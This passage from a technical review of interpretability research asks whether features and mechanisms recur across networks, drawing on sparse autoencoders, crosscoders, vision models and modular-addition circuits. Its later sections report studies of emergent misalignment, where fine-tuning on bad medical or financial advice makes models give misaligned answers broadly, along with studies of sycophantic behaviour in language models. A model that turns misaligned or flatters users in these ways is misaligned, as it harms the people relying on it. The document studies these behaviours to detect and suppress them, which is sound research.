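Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. With k at 64, activation frequency scored 0.61, crowding 0.82 and all six statistics together 0.87. These scores are somewhat inflated because the test left out features that matched in only one of the other two dictionaries, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

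Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more stable than less crowded ones. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to offer more ways to place the directions. They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts to which every training run devotes many features.

The random rotation preserves how directions are packed within each dictionary but destroys the correspondence between dictionaries. After the rotation, crowding predicted the best matches no better than chance, so packing alone does not explain the link between crowding and stability, even though both depend on cosine similarities.

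The prediction rule, fitted to Pythia-70M, also worked on other models. It scored 0.85 on Pythia-160M, almost as high as a rule fitted to that model. On GPT-2 Small it scored 0.41, which rose to 0.77 when Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads. The result is about which kinds of features repeat within each model, so it does not show that Pythia and GPT-2 have the same features.

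### Why the most important features repeated least

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the features that mattered most were less stable across seeds than random features. They ranked features by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match under another seed, compared with between 19 and 27 of 50 random features.

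This happens because a few activation entries take enormous values at a few token positions, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. TopK can reconstruct this dominant direction in many equally good ways.

Suppose the dictionary has to reconstruct the vector (10, 0), where the first axis is the dominant direction. It can use one feature along (1, 0) with an activation of 10, or two features along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with an activation of 10, because their sideways parts cancel. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the sideways parts can point almost anywhere. If a second autoencoder learns a pair whose sideways parts are perpendicular to those of the first pair, a feature from one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with a feature from the other, and the two do not match.

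This example also shows why such features look important. The parts of the two features perpendicular to the dominant direction cancel, so removing one feature leaves a perpendicular error of 8.7. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the perpendicular part of each top feature, and this did at least 88% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

They tried three changes to the training:

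| Change | Top 50 features shared, before | After | Effect on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the sum of the activations (GPT-2) | 6.4% | 94.9% | Less than 1% change |
| Start one feature along the dominant direction (GPT-2) | 5.5% | 68% | Slightly worse |
| Remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards (affected models) | 4–39.5% | 73–99.5% | Better, by up to a third |

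In the example, the pair of features needs a total activation of 20 and the single feature only 10, so a penalty on activations should favour the single feature. With the penalty, however, the number of features partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. Training with different seeds now mostly produced the same ones. The penalty clearly improves repeatability, but not just by replacing many features with one.

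Removing the dominant direction mainly changed which features ranked highest. Across whole dictionaries, sharing stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability at the top of the ranking but little of the instability elsewhere.

The dominant direction also inflates the fraction of variance explained, the usual measure of reconstruction. If that direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance, an autoencoder that reproduces it perfectly and ignores everything else will explain 99.9%. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

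### Larger dictionaries and different data

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about stability. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a large fixed set. Under this assumption and some conditions on the data, they prove that a dictionary too small for the whole set will approximately recover the most common features. A larger dictionary will keep these and add rarer ones.

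In tests on two models that turn a text into a single vector, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of around 4,000 had matches in dictionaries of all five larger sizes, up to about 131,000. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal components, most pairs shared none and no pair shared more than 15%.

These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's lower figure of 30%. That figure covers every feature in a dictionary, whereas a small dictionary, according to Peng and colleagues' theory, contains mostly common features. The theory fits less well with the finding that frequency only weakly predicted stability in Pythia-70M. If common features are the ones that recur, frequency should have been a better predictor.

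### Matching separate dictionaries

The simplest way to compare models is to train a dictionary on each and match the features afterwards. Son, Rathore and colleagues did this for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in *Semantic Convergence* (2025). They paired the features whose activations correlated most strongly over the same tokens, then compared the geometry of the paired features' weights, treating each pair as one observation.

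One measure, SVCCA, finds combinations of weights in one model that correlate with combinations in the other. The score was 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, and about 0.35 in the early layers. It stayed below 0.04 when features were paired at random.

Choosing the best pairs inflates the correlation between their activations, so random pairs are too lenient a baseline for that correlation. The comparison of weights is more convincing because the weights weren't used directly to choose the pairs. But the two measures disagree about where the models are most alike, since the activation correlations peaked at the larger model's last layer, where the SVCCA similarity of the weights was low. The two models also belong to the same family, and similar training data could account for much of the agreement.

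### How a joint dictionary can mislead

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on several models at once. Each feature has one activation for a given token but a separate decoder direction for each model. In a crosscoder trained on models A and B, if a feature's direction for B has almost zero length, researchers usually conclude that only A has the feature. Crosscoders are therefore a standard tool for finding what fine-tuning has changed.

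However, the training objective can produce this pattern even when both models have the feature. A common version adds a penalty for each active feature, equal to λ times its activation times the sum of its decoder lengths. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length s to a model's activations whenever it is present, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length u. For that model, training minimises

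(s − u)² + λu

The best length u for a feature of strength s is u = s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 in model A has a length of 0.8. If the same feature has a strength of 0.15 in model B, its length there is zero. The feature then appears exclusive to A, although it is only weaker in B.

Combining a shared feature into one entry also doesn't lower the crosscoder's penalty. The penalty for an entry used by both models is the sum of its two decoder lengths. Two separate entries, one for each model, have the same total penalty, so a feature that both models have can appear as two exclusive ones.

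TopK has the opposite tendency. Two entries would take two of the k places, so it favors merging features, and it may merge different features that often occur together in text.

Joint selection can also create correlation directly. Suppose a joint dictionary activates an entry for two models on the same 1% of tokens. The two activations are independent on those tokens, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and both are zero on all others. Their correlation across all tokens is about 0.8, even though neither activation helps predict the other when the entry is active.

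### SharedSAE

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, designed a joint dictionary that can also run on one model at a time. They trained it on four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The models split text into tokens differently, so the method compares them at points where they have all read the same text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. Training proceeds as follows:

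1. Each encoder scores every feature in the shared dictionary.
2. The method rescales each model's scores to the same overall size, adds them up and selects the k features with the highest totals. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model makes the selection alone.
3. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from that model's scores for the selected features.
4. Each decoder also reconstructs its model's activations from every other model's scores.

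When features were selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Reconstructing one model from another's scores explained 74.9%.

Ognev and colleagues knew that joint selection could inflate the correlations. An earlier method called SPARC had more strongly correlated activations than SharedSAE when all the models selected features together, but SharedSAE had the stronger correlations when each model selected alone. Its correlations were also 1.8 times as high as those between separate dictionaries matched afterwards, even though the matching paired each feature with its best available partner.

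Selecting alone removes the artefact in the example above but not the influence of training, because step 4 directly rewards encoders for giving the same feature similar scores in every model. An encoder can also extract information that its model contains but never uses. The result is therefore good evidence that the four models contain much of the same information in a form a simple encoder can read, but weaker evidence that they divide that information into the same features.

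A count of shared and exclusive features means little without the method that produced it, because different dictionaries can give different results for the same models. In another comparison, all four models used most of SharedSAE's features about equally. In the other joint dictionaries, nearly all of a typical feature's activity in at least one pair of those models came from just one of the two.

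A useful control would replace one of the four models with an untrained copy. Any sharing that remained would come from the text, the architecture or the training of the dictionary.

### A shared activation space

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connected models through an ordinary space of 3,072 dimensions instead of a shared layer of sparse features. Each model has a linear map into the space and another out of it, and all the models share two small networks. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of each model's representations from those of every other model. It also pulls different models' representations of the same text together and pushes representations of different texts apart.

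The researchers trained the space on four models, then froze it and added a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, by fitting only its two maps. They then took a text's representation from one model and looked for the same text among 3,600 representations from another, where a random guess would be right 0.03% of the time. For text like the training data, the closest representation was the right one at least 99.6% of the time, including for OLMo. For texts about particular behaviours, many of them similar in meaning, it was right 61% to 79% of the time.

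A classifier trained on the four models' shared representations also recognised properties such as toxicity and sentiment in OLMo without retraining. On the same ranking scale as before, its average score was 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original four models.

However, Kim and colleagues chose the models for compatibility. Before training, they fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and kept a candidate only if the map retrieved the right text more than half of the time. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%. The high scores therefore come from models already known to be easy to align, and the failures suggest that some models are organised quite differently, at least as measured by a linear map.

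Retrieval is also a limited test of shared features, because two models can pass it if both encode enough about a text to identify it and the learned maps can translate between their encodings.

### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

The largest comparison avoids joint training altogether. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, analysed each of 162 image models separately and then asked which dimensions recurred:

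1. Run the model on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and record the activations in the layer before the output.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of images, Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where zᵢ is the activation vector for image i and σ sets the scale.
3. Find a table W with 50 columns and no negative entries such that WWᵀ is as close as possible to S. Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each image belongs to it.
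4. For every pair of models, match the 50 dimensions one to one so that the total squared cosine similarity is as high as possible.
5. Average each dimension's squared similarity to its partners in the other 161 models.

Rotating a model's activations does not change the distances between images, so the models do not need to be aligned before step 2. In step 4, each image is one observation.

Suppose a dimension in one model has the same positive value for 100 images of dogs and is zero for all other images. Its partner in another model has equal positive values for those 100 images and 100 images of wolves, and is zero for the rest. Their squared cosine similarity is 100² / (100 × 200) = 0.5.

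Columns without negative entries always overlap a little, even if they are unrelated. Mahner and colleagues estimated the overlap expected by chance by shuffling the order of the images in one model, and corrected the scores for it. After the correction, the 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. The results also vary between runs. When they repeated the analysis on the same model, the median score was 0.84, so the best dimensions reached about 64% of the realistic maximum.

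The models' ranking by score stayed largely the same on a different set of images, which showed objects in cluttered scenes (rank correlation 0.81), and when whole families of models were left out (0.83). Leaving out families helps check whether the scores depend on shared ancestry, since the collection includes some models along with fine-tuned versions of them.

When people looked at the images in each dimension, they could usually find a theme in the widely shared ones. They found no clear theme in 78% of the dimensions in the lowest range of sharing scores, compared with 4% in the highest range. In that highest range, 80% of the dimensions grouped images at least partly by the kind of object or another concept. Colour, texture and other visual properties were less prominent among the widely shared dimensions.

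Removing dimensions that few models shared lost about as much information from a model's similarity matrix as removing widely shared ones. A large part of each model's organisation is therefore unique to it or shared with only a few similar models.

### What training adds

Shuffling the images removes every correspondence between two models, including any that arises only because both received the same images. Mahner and colleagues therefore also scored random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks. All three scored near the bottom of the scale, so the dimensions that trained models share do not come directly from the pixels or the architecture.

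These scores depend on which networks are compared. An untrained network can score near zero against trained ones and still resemble other untrained networks, for instance because they all respond to brightness. Scoring untrained networks only against each other would measure this resemblance. Even if they agreed well above chance, their low scores against trained networks would still indicate that training replaces whatever untrained networks have in common.

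The study's conclusion that no single design choice explains which models have widely shared dimensions also depends on which models are compared. Accuracy and size had almost no correlation with a model's average score, and architecture had no significant effect among 64 models trained to classify the same images. But 25 networks from the Taskonomy project, each trained on a different visual task, scored far below the rest. Of these 25, the networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest.

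Many of the 162 models were trained to classify objects, so a dimension useful for that task will resemble dimensions in many other models, while one useful for estimating depth will have few matches. The training task may therefore matter more than the overall conclusion suggests. Some of the other comparisons involved only nine or ten models, too few to rule out moderate effects.

Models with higher average scores were better at predicting activity in a part of the macaque visual system that responds to objects, with a correlation of 0.74. They were also better at predicting which of three images people would choose as the odd one out. Within each model, the more widely shared half of the dimensions predicted 42% of these choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. This small difference suggests that the shared dimensions are not just a product of how researchers usually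 train image models.

### A shared core in language models

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for common structure behind two behaviours in 23 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The behaviours were sycophancy (going along with a user's stated opinion) and getting stuck in repetition. They worked with neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features.

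For each model, they trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour from the neurons and kept the small set of neurons it relied on most. They described these neurons in two ways. One was simply their activations. The other was each neuron's share of its layer's output:

share = (u · m) / ‖m‖²

Here u is the neuron's contribution to the output and m is the sum of all the contributions. If two neurons contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), m is (3, 4), and their shares are 9/25 and 16/25. A neuron whose contribution opposes m has a negative share.

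Wang and colleagues then reduced each description to a few principal components and aligned the models with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of components in two models that correlate most strongly over the same examples. The models partly aligned in both descriptions. The structure they shared was more consistent in the output shares, while the activations differed more between model families. The models may therefore be more alike in what these neurons contribute to the output than in when they are active.

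The method guarantees some of this agreement because, in every model, it selects neurons that distinguish examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Suppose a component averages +1 for examples with the behaviour and −1 for those without, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. If two models each have such a component and half of the examples show the behaviour, the components will have a correlation of 0.8 even if they are uncorrelated within each group. Measuring the correlation separately within each group would remove this effect and show whether the components also vary together among sycophantic answers.

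## Tests by intervention and against known mechanisms

If the units in a coupled group carry out a computation together, removing them should damage that computation more than any other. If several networks share the mechanism, removing the corresponding units from another network should do the same damage. Removing universal neurons from GPT-2 tested only the first prediction. It is also hard to know whether a search found the right group in a language model, because nobody knows the true mechanism. Small networks that learn arithmetic are useful for checking a search because researchers have worked out much of what they compute.

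### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks that learn this task and others like it. They built on earlier work by Nanda and colleagues, who had found that a network can add numbers by adding angles. With a modulus of 7, a network could compute 5 + 4 = 2 as follows:

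1. Pick a frequency f and place each number x on a circle at an angle of f·x·360°/7. With f = 1, the number 5 is at 257° and 4 is at 206°.
2. Add the two angles, using cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and the matching formula for the sine. The total is 463°, which is the same position as 103°.
3. Give each possible answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between this position and c's own position. The number 2 is at 103°, so its score is 1.
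4. Repeat for other frequencies, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

The scores depend only on how far an answer is from the correct one, counting around the circle in either direction:

| Frequencies used | Correct answer | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
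| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Any one frequency is enough to rank the correct answer first, but only by 0.38. Two frequencies increase the lead to 1.60. A network therefore benefits from learning several frequencies, but no set has a strong advantage over another.

Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is a special case of a more general algorithm. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. A representation assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination ab. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries)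 of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is highest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and each frequency gives a different representation.

"A Toy Model of Universality" examines in detail one network trained to combine two reorderings, a and b, of five objects. Of its 128 neurons, seven represented only whether a reordering is odd or even, 119 used a representation ρ that assigns each reordering a 4 × 4 matrix, and two were never active. The network's loss was 0.0000024. Removing the directions that carried the product ρ(ab) raised it to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.8 of random guessing. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately changed nothing, as expected if the network computes its output from ρ(ab). Replacing the neurons' activity with the exact matrix entries reduced the original loss by 70%.

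This is unusually strong evidence, because the theory predicted which parts would matter and which would not. Chughtai and colleagues then repeated the analysis on seven mathematical groups, with four seeds each and two architectures. Removing the predicted parts raised the average loss to at least 5.9 in every case. Keeping only those parts usually left the loss very low, although it rose from almost zero to 0.26 for transformers adding modulo 118.

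Networks trained from different seeds did not always learn the same representations. Over 50 runs on the five-object task, most networks learned two representations, usually the two described above, but some learned different ones or more than two. The transformers consistently learned fewer than the simpler networks. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks draw on the same family of circuits, but which circuits each one learns is partly arbitrary.

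### What a search for coupled weights would miss

Suppose that we did not know the algorithm and looked for coupled weights across many networks that add modulo 7. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that neurons in the first layer are close to simple waves. The weight from the input number i to such a neuron is

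wᵢ = cos(2πf(i − s)/7)

where f is the neuron's frequency and s shifts the wave along. If s is random, the correlation between w₀ and w₁ across networks is 0.62 when the neuron has frequency 1, −0.22 at frequency 2 and −0.90 at frequency 3. If the networks choose among these frequencies at random, the correlation in the whole population is the average of the three, about −0.17. With a modulus of 59 it would be −0.02. The strong dependence within each frequency almost disappears when we pool the networks.

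A relation that does not depend on the frequency survives pooling, but it takes four weights:

w₁(w₁ + w₃) = w₂(w₀ + w₂)

This holds for every frequency and every shift. A search based on correlations between pairs would not find it.

Matching neurons between networks can miss a shared mechanism when the networks use different frequencies. Over all pairs of input numbers, the preactivations of two neurons with different frequencies have a correlation of exactly zero. If network A uses only frequency 1 and network B only frequency 2, a matching procedure will find no good matches, and the networks will seem to have nothing in common. But B treats the number x just as A treats 2x, so relabelling the inputs makes their neurons match. McCracken and colleagues use this kind of relabelling to compare neurons of different frequencies.

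A search would do much better if its columns recorded the strength of each frequency in a network's incoming and outgoing weights, which we could measure with a Fourier transform. The algorithm only works if the same frequencies appear in both sets of weights, so each frequency's two strengths should rise and fall together across seeds. This coupled group would reflect the mechanism, but someone would first have to think of looking at frequencies. The circular arrangement is very common, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies that found it in modular addition.

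### Clocks, pizzas and one abstract algorithm

Even modular addition may have more than one algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock and describes another, the Pizza, which adds the two points on the circle as vectors instead of adding their angles. The sum points halfway between the two numbers, and it is shorter when they are further apart. Here are three pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7, using frequency 1:

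| Pair | Clock: direction | Pizza: direction | Pizza: distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 103° | 51° | 2.00 |
| 5 and 4 | 103° | 231° | 1.80 |
| 6 and 3 | 103° | 231° | 0.45 |

The Clock puts all three pairs at the same point. The Pizza puts the first pair in the opposite direction from the other two, so later steps must treat opposite directions alike. The signal for 6 and 3 is also weak, although frequency 2 gives that pair a distance of 1.80. Removing frequency 2 should therefore harm performance on particular pairs of inputs much more in a Pizza network than in a Clock network, even if both networks usually give the right answer.

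*The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks switch sharply between the two algorithms as their width and attention strength change, and that they often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different circuits. They downloaded one of the original networks of each kind, grouped the neurons by frequency, and ran principal component analysis on the inputs to each group. In both networks, two components accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the disc expected of a Pizza circuit. In a simpler architecture that keeps the two numbers separate, four components each accounted for about 25% of the variance, and the points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the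 shape depends on how the neurons' shifts for the two numbers are related.

Their result is good evidence that the supposed Clock networks do not produce the Clock's circle at the inputs to the first layer of neurons. However, networks with the same representation there could still process it differently afterwards. Removing corresponding frequencies from both kinds of network and comparing which input pairs each gets wrong would test more directly whether they do.

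McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that all these networks use one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 6 = 2 × 3. A wave of frequency 2 modulo 6 is positive only at 0 and 3, so it picks out the multiples of 3. A wave of frequency 3 separates even numbers from odd ones. Together, they identify a sum that is an odd multiple of 3 as 3.

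A modulus of 7 has no such factors, but a wave of frequency 2 centred on 0 is still positive only for 0, 3 and 4. Each neuron narrows the answer down to a set like this, and several frequencies together identify it. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four frequencies for modulus 59, or eight for modulus 5,900, are enough to give at least an even chance that the correct answer outscores every other by 10% of the maximum score.

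They also tested the description by replacing the neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. Transformers needed a more complicated wave after the first layer.

The disagreement is partly about how much detail a mechanism includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. At that level of description, the networks do the same thing. But the description does not determine which frequencies a network uses, so predicting the effect of removing frequency 2 from a new network requires measuring that network's frequencies first. Anyone claiming a shared mechanism has to state both the level of description and the intervention that the networks should respond to in the same way.

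### Splitting a network's weights into removable parts

In modular addition, the theory identifies which parts to remove. Parameter decomposition is meant to find such parts without a theory. It splits one network's weights into components and trains those components to be removable whenever the network does not need them.

The simplest component is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. For example:

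| | Reads | Writes | As a matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | [1 1; 0 0] |
| Component 2 | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | [0 0; 1 −1] |
| Their sum, the layer's weights | | | [1 1; 1 −1] |

For the input (3, 3), component 2 reads 3 − 3 = 0, so we can remove it without changing the output, (6, 0). For the input (2, −2), we can remove component 1 instead. Each of the layer's four weights matters for both inputs, so looking at individual weights would not reveal this division.

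*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) introduced a version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. The components and a small remainder must add up to the original weights. A second network predicts how important each component is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down so that as few components as possible count as important. It also penalises any change in the model's predictions when unimportant components are wholly or partly removed.

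The result depends on which components the method removes together. Suppose that, for some token, component A adds 5 to a score and component B subtracts 5. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so both are important. But removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant components at once could miss them. With thousands of components, there are too many combinations to try, so VPD searches for those whose removal does the most damage and trains the components to withstand it.

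Braun and colleagues report that parameter decomposition can recover the known mechanisms in toy models, including mechanisms spread over several neurons or layers. Earlier work used the method to find induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial induction task.

The researchers then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. According to the *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the interpretability company where the work took place, the model's 24 weight matrices yielded only about 10,000 components. Many were active in recognisable contexts, and some attention computations were spread over several heads. One component responded to the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". When the researchers edited it to favour the letter "o", the model completed emoticons as shocked faces. The edit's side effects were about as small as those of fine-tuning, though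 fine-tuning performed better overall.

Components that are important for the same tokens form a coupled group, where each row of the data is a token. VPD can cluster these components, but Braun and colleagues seldom needed to because single components were usually interpretable. These groups are closer to mechanisms than groups based on correlation alone, because the method requires the model to work without the other components.

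The language-model results come from one trained network, so they do not show whether the same components would appear in a network trained from another seed. As with sparse autoencoders, the natural first check is to repeat the decomposition on the same network with a new decomposition seed. To compare networks trained from two seeds, one could decompose each separately and match components whose importance rises and falls together over the same text. If matched components share a mechanism, removing them should harm the same predictions in both networks.

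### Moving a direction between fine-tuned models

Transfer tests have gone further in fine-tuned models, where the units already correspond. Many of them concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. (Misalignment here means behaviour contrary to human aims and has nothing to do with matching units.)

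To find a misalignment direction, researchers average a model's activations separately over misaligned and aligned answers, then take the difference. They can then scale this direction to a vector v of length 1 and remove it from an activation h by replacing h with h − (h·v)v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). In a transfer test, v comes from one model and h from another.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), made this test widely known. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that the 2025 paper's directions from models trained on different harmful data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. The 2025 paper also found that a direction from one model could suppress misaligned behaviour in another.

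Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, examined three public models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a sharing index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

Nadaf also found a likely reason. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he gave the base model identical answers preceded by a description of either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and recorded how its activations differed. This gave a small subspace that was similar across four subject areas. He then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing this subspace from its activations:

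| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data | 27.7% |
| Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions | 27.5% |
| Adding the subspace to the base model, with no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

The random subspace carried less of the model's activity than the real one, so removing it disturbed the model less. Removing the real subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. In a model that had already undergone harmful fine-tuning, removing the real subspace cut misalignment by only about 36%, so other parts of the model probably contribute too.

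If the subspace was already in the base model, the three fine-tuned models inherited it, so together they count as only one observation of how training produces such a mechanism.

Having the same base does not guarantee that a direction transfers. Li and colleagues compared directions within two base models, using harmful training data in different formats:

| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
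|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

In the fourth row, only the format changed. Li and colleagues then tested the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. A direction that transfers among several datasets can therefore depend on something those datasets have in common, such as being written as advice.

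All of these comparisons are between models with the same base model. Moving a direction between models with different bases would first require a map between their activation spaces, and an error in that map could make the transfer fail.

### Transplanting attention heads

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) combines most of the steps needed to test whether a mechanism is shared. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on medical, financial and sports data. For each of 368 attention heads, they copied the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the activations toward the misalignment direction.

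Three heads were among the top five in all three models. We would expect about 0.01 such heads by chance, even if we count only the six layers that contained any of the top heads. But chance is a weak comparison because the models share a base, and a head well placed to influence the direction in the base model will probably rank highly in every model fine-tuned from it.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the base model while it generated answers. As a control, they replaced ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer:

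| Model | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top heads did better than all ten random sets in each model, and the answers remained coherent. With only ten sets, the lowest possible p-value for one model is 1/11, or about 0.09. Confidence intervals for the differences, based on resampling the prompts, excluded zero, but there were only nine prompts. The random sets also did not match the top heads in how much fine-tuning had changed their output.

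The transplant is a stricter test. Haseeb and Tahir copied the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tuned model into another and measured the receiving model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones:

recovery = (preference with donor heads − preference with base heads) / (original preference − preference with base heads)

In the financial model, the preference was 0.013 originally, −0.107 with the base model's heads and −0.037 with the medical model's heads. The medical model's heads therefore recovered 0.070 of the 0.120 drop, or about 0.58. Averaging the ratio over prompts instead gives 0.59. The other five transplants recovered between 0.83 and 1.19.

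This is decent evidence that the heads have partly interchangeable functions. A transplant from a harmless fine-tuned model would strengthen it by showing how much of the recovery comes from fine-tuning in general. The transplant test also used fixed answers written by the medical model, so it did not measure whether the receiving model would produce misaligned answers itself. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that they have not established whether the same heads would recur under independent training seeds or in other architectures.

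### A protocol for new training runs

A full test would find groups in one set of runs and predict what removing them will do in another. For a small network, it could go as follows:

1. Train 30 networks from new seeds with the same data and settings, and set ten of them aside. Check that the runs really have different initial weights and data orders.
2. Align the units of the other 20 networks and search for coupled groups. Keep a group only if it appears in both halves of the 20 and not in suitable null data, such as networks trained on scrambled targets.
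3. Remove each group from the 20 networks, replacing its activations with their averages, and record how much the loss rises for each kind of input. The average over networks is the prediction for the new runs.
4. Choose 99 control groups with the same number of units in each layer. Match them for weight norm, using the length of each unit's incoming weights multiplied by the length of its outgoing weights, and for the average size of their output. Make a prediction for each control group in the same way.
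5. Record all the predictions before examining the ten new networks.
6. Find the corresponding units in the new networks using inputs that play no part in the final test. Carry the control groups over by the same procedure, so that a poor alignment affects them equally.
7. Remove the groups from the new networks and measure both the total damage and how well the prediction matches the pattern across kinds of input.
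8. Copy each group's activations from one new network into another, and check whether the output changes as the donor's input would predict.

Multiplying the two lengths in step 4 cancels out any rescaling of ReLU units, and matching for output size keeps the disturbances comparable.

The analysis should treat each new network as one observation, however many inputs it processes. A group no different from its controls would have an even chance of beating their median in each network, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in all ten. Testing several groups would require a correction for multiple comparisons. With 99 control groups, the lowest possible p-value within a single network is 0.01.

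The pattern of damage across inputs is more informative than the total damage. If removing a group always hurts performance but harms different inputs in each network, the group may be important in every network but do different jobs, or the alignment may be wrong. If the damage is small everywhere, the network may have a backup that takes over. Removing the group together with its likely backups would help distinguish this case from one in which the group does nothing.

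For fine-tuned models, the new runs should also include models with a different base, to check that the mechanism was not simply inherited.

Modular addition is a sensible first test of the protocol. If the new networks use different frequencies, matching their neurons directly will fail in step 6, even though the networks share an algorithm. Matching the neurons after relabelling the inputs should make the test succeed. A version of the protocol that cannot recover this known mechanism could not reliably rule out a shared mechanism in a language model.
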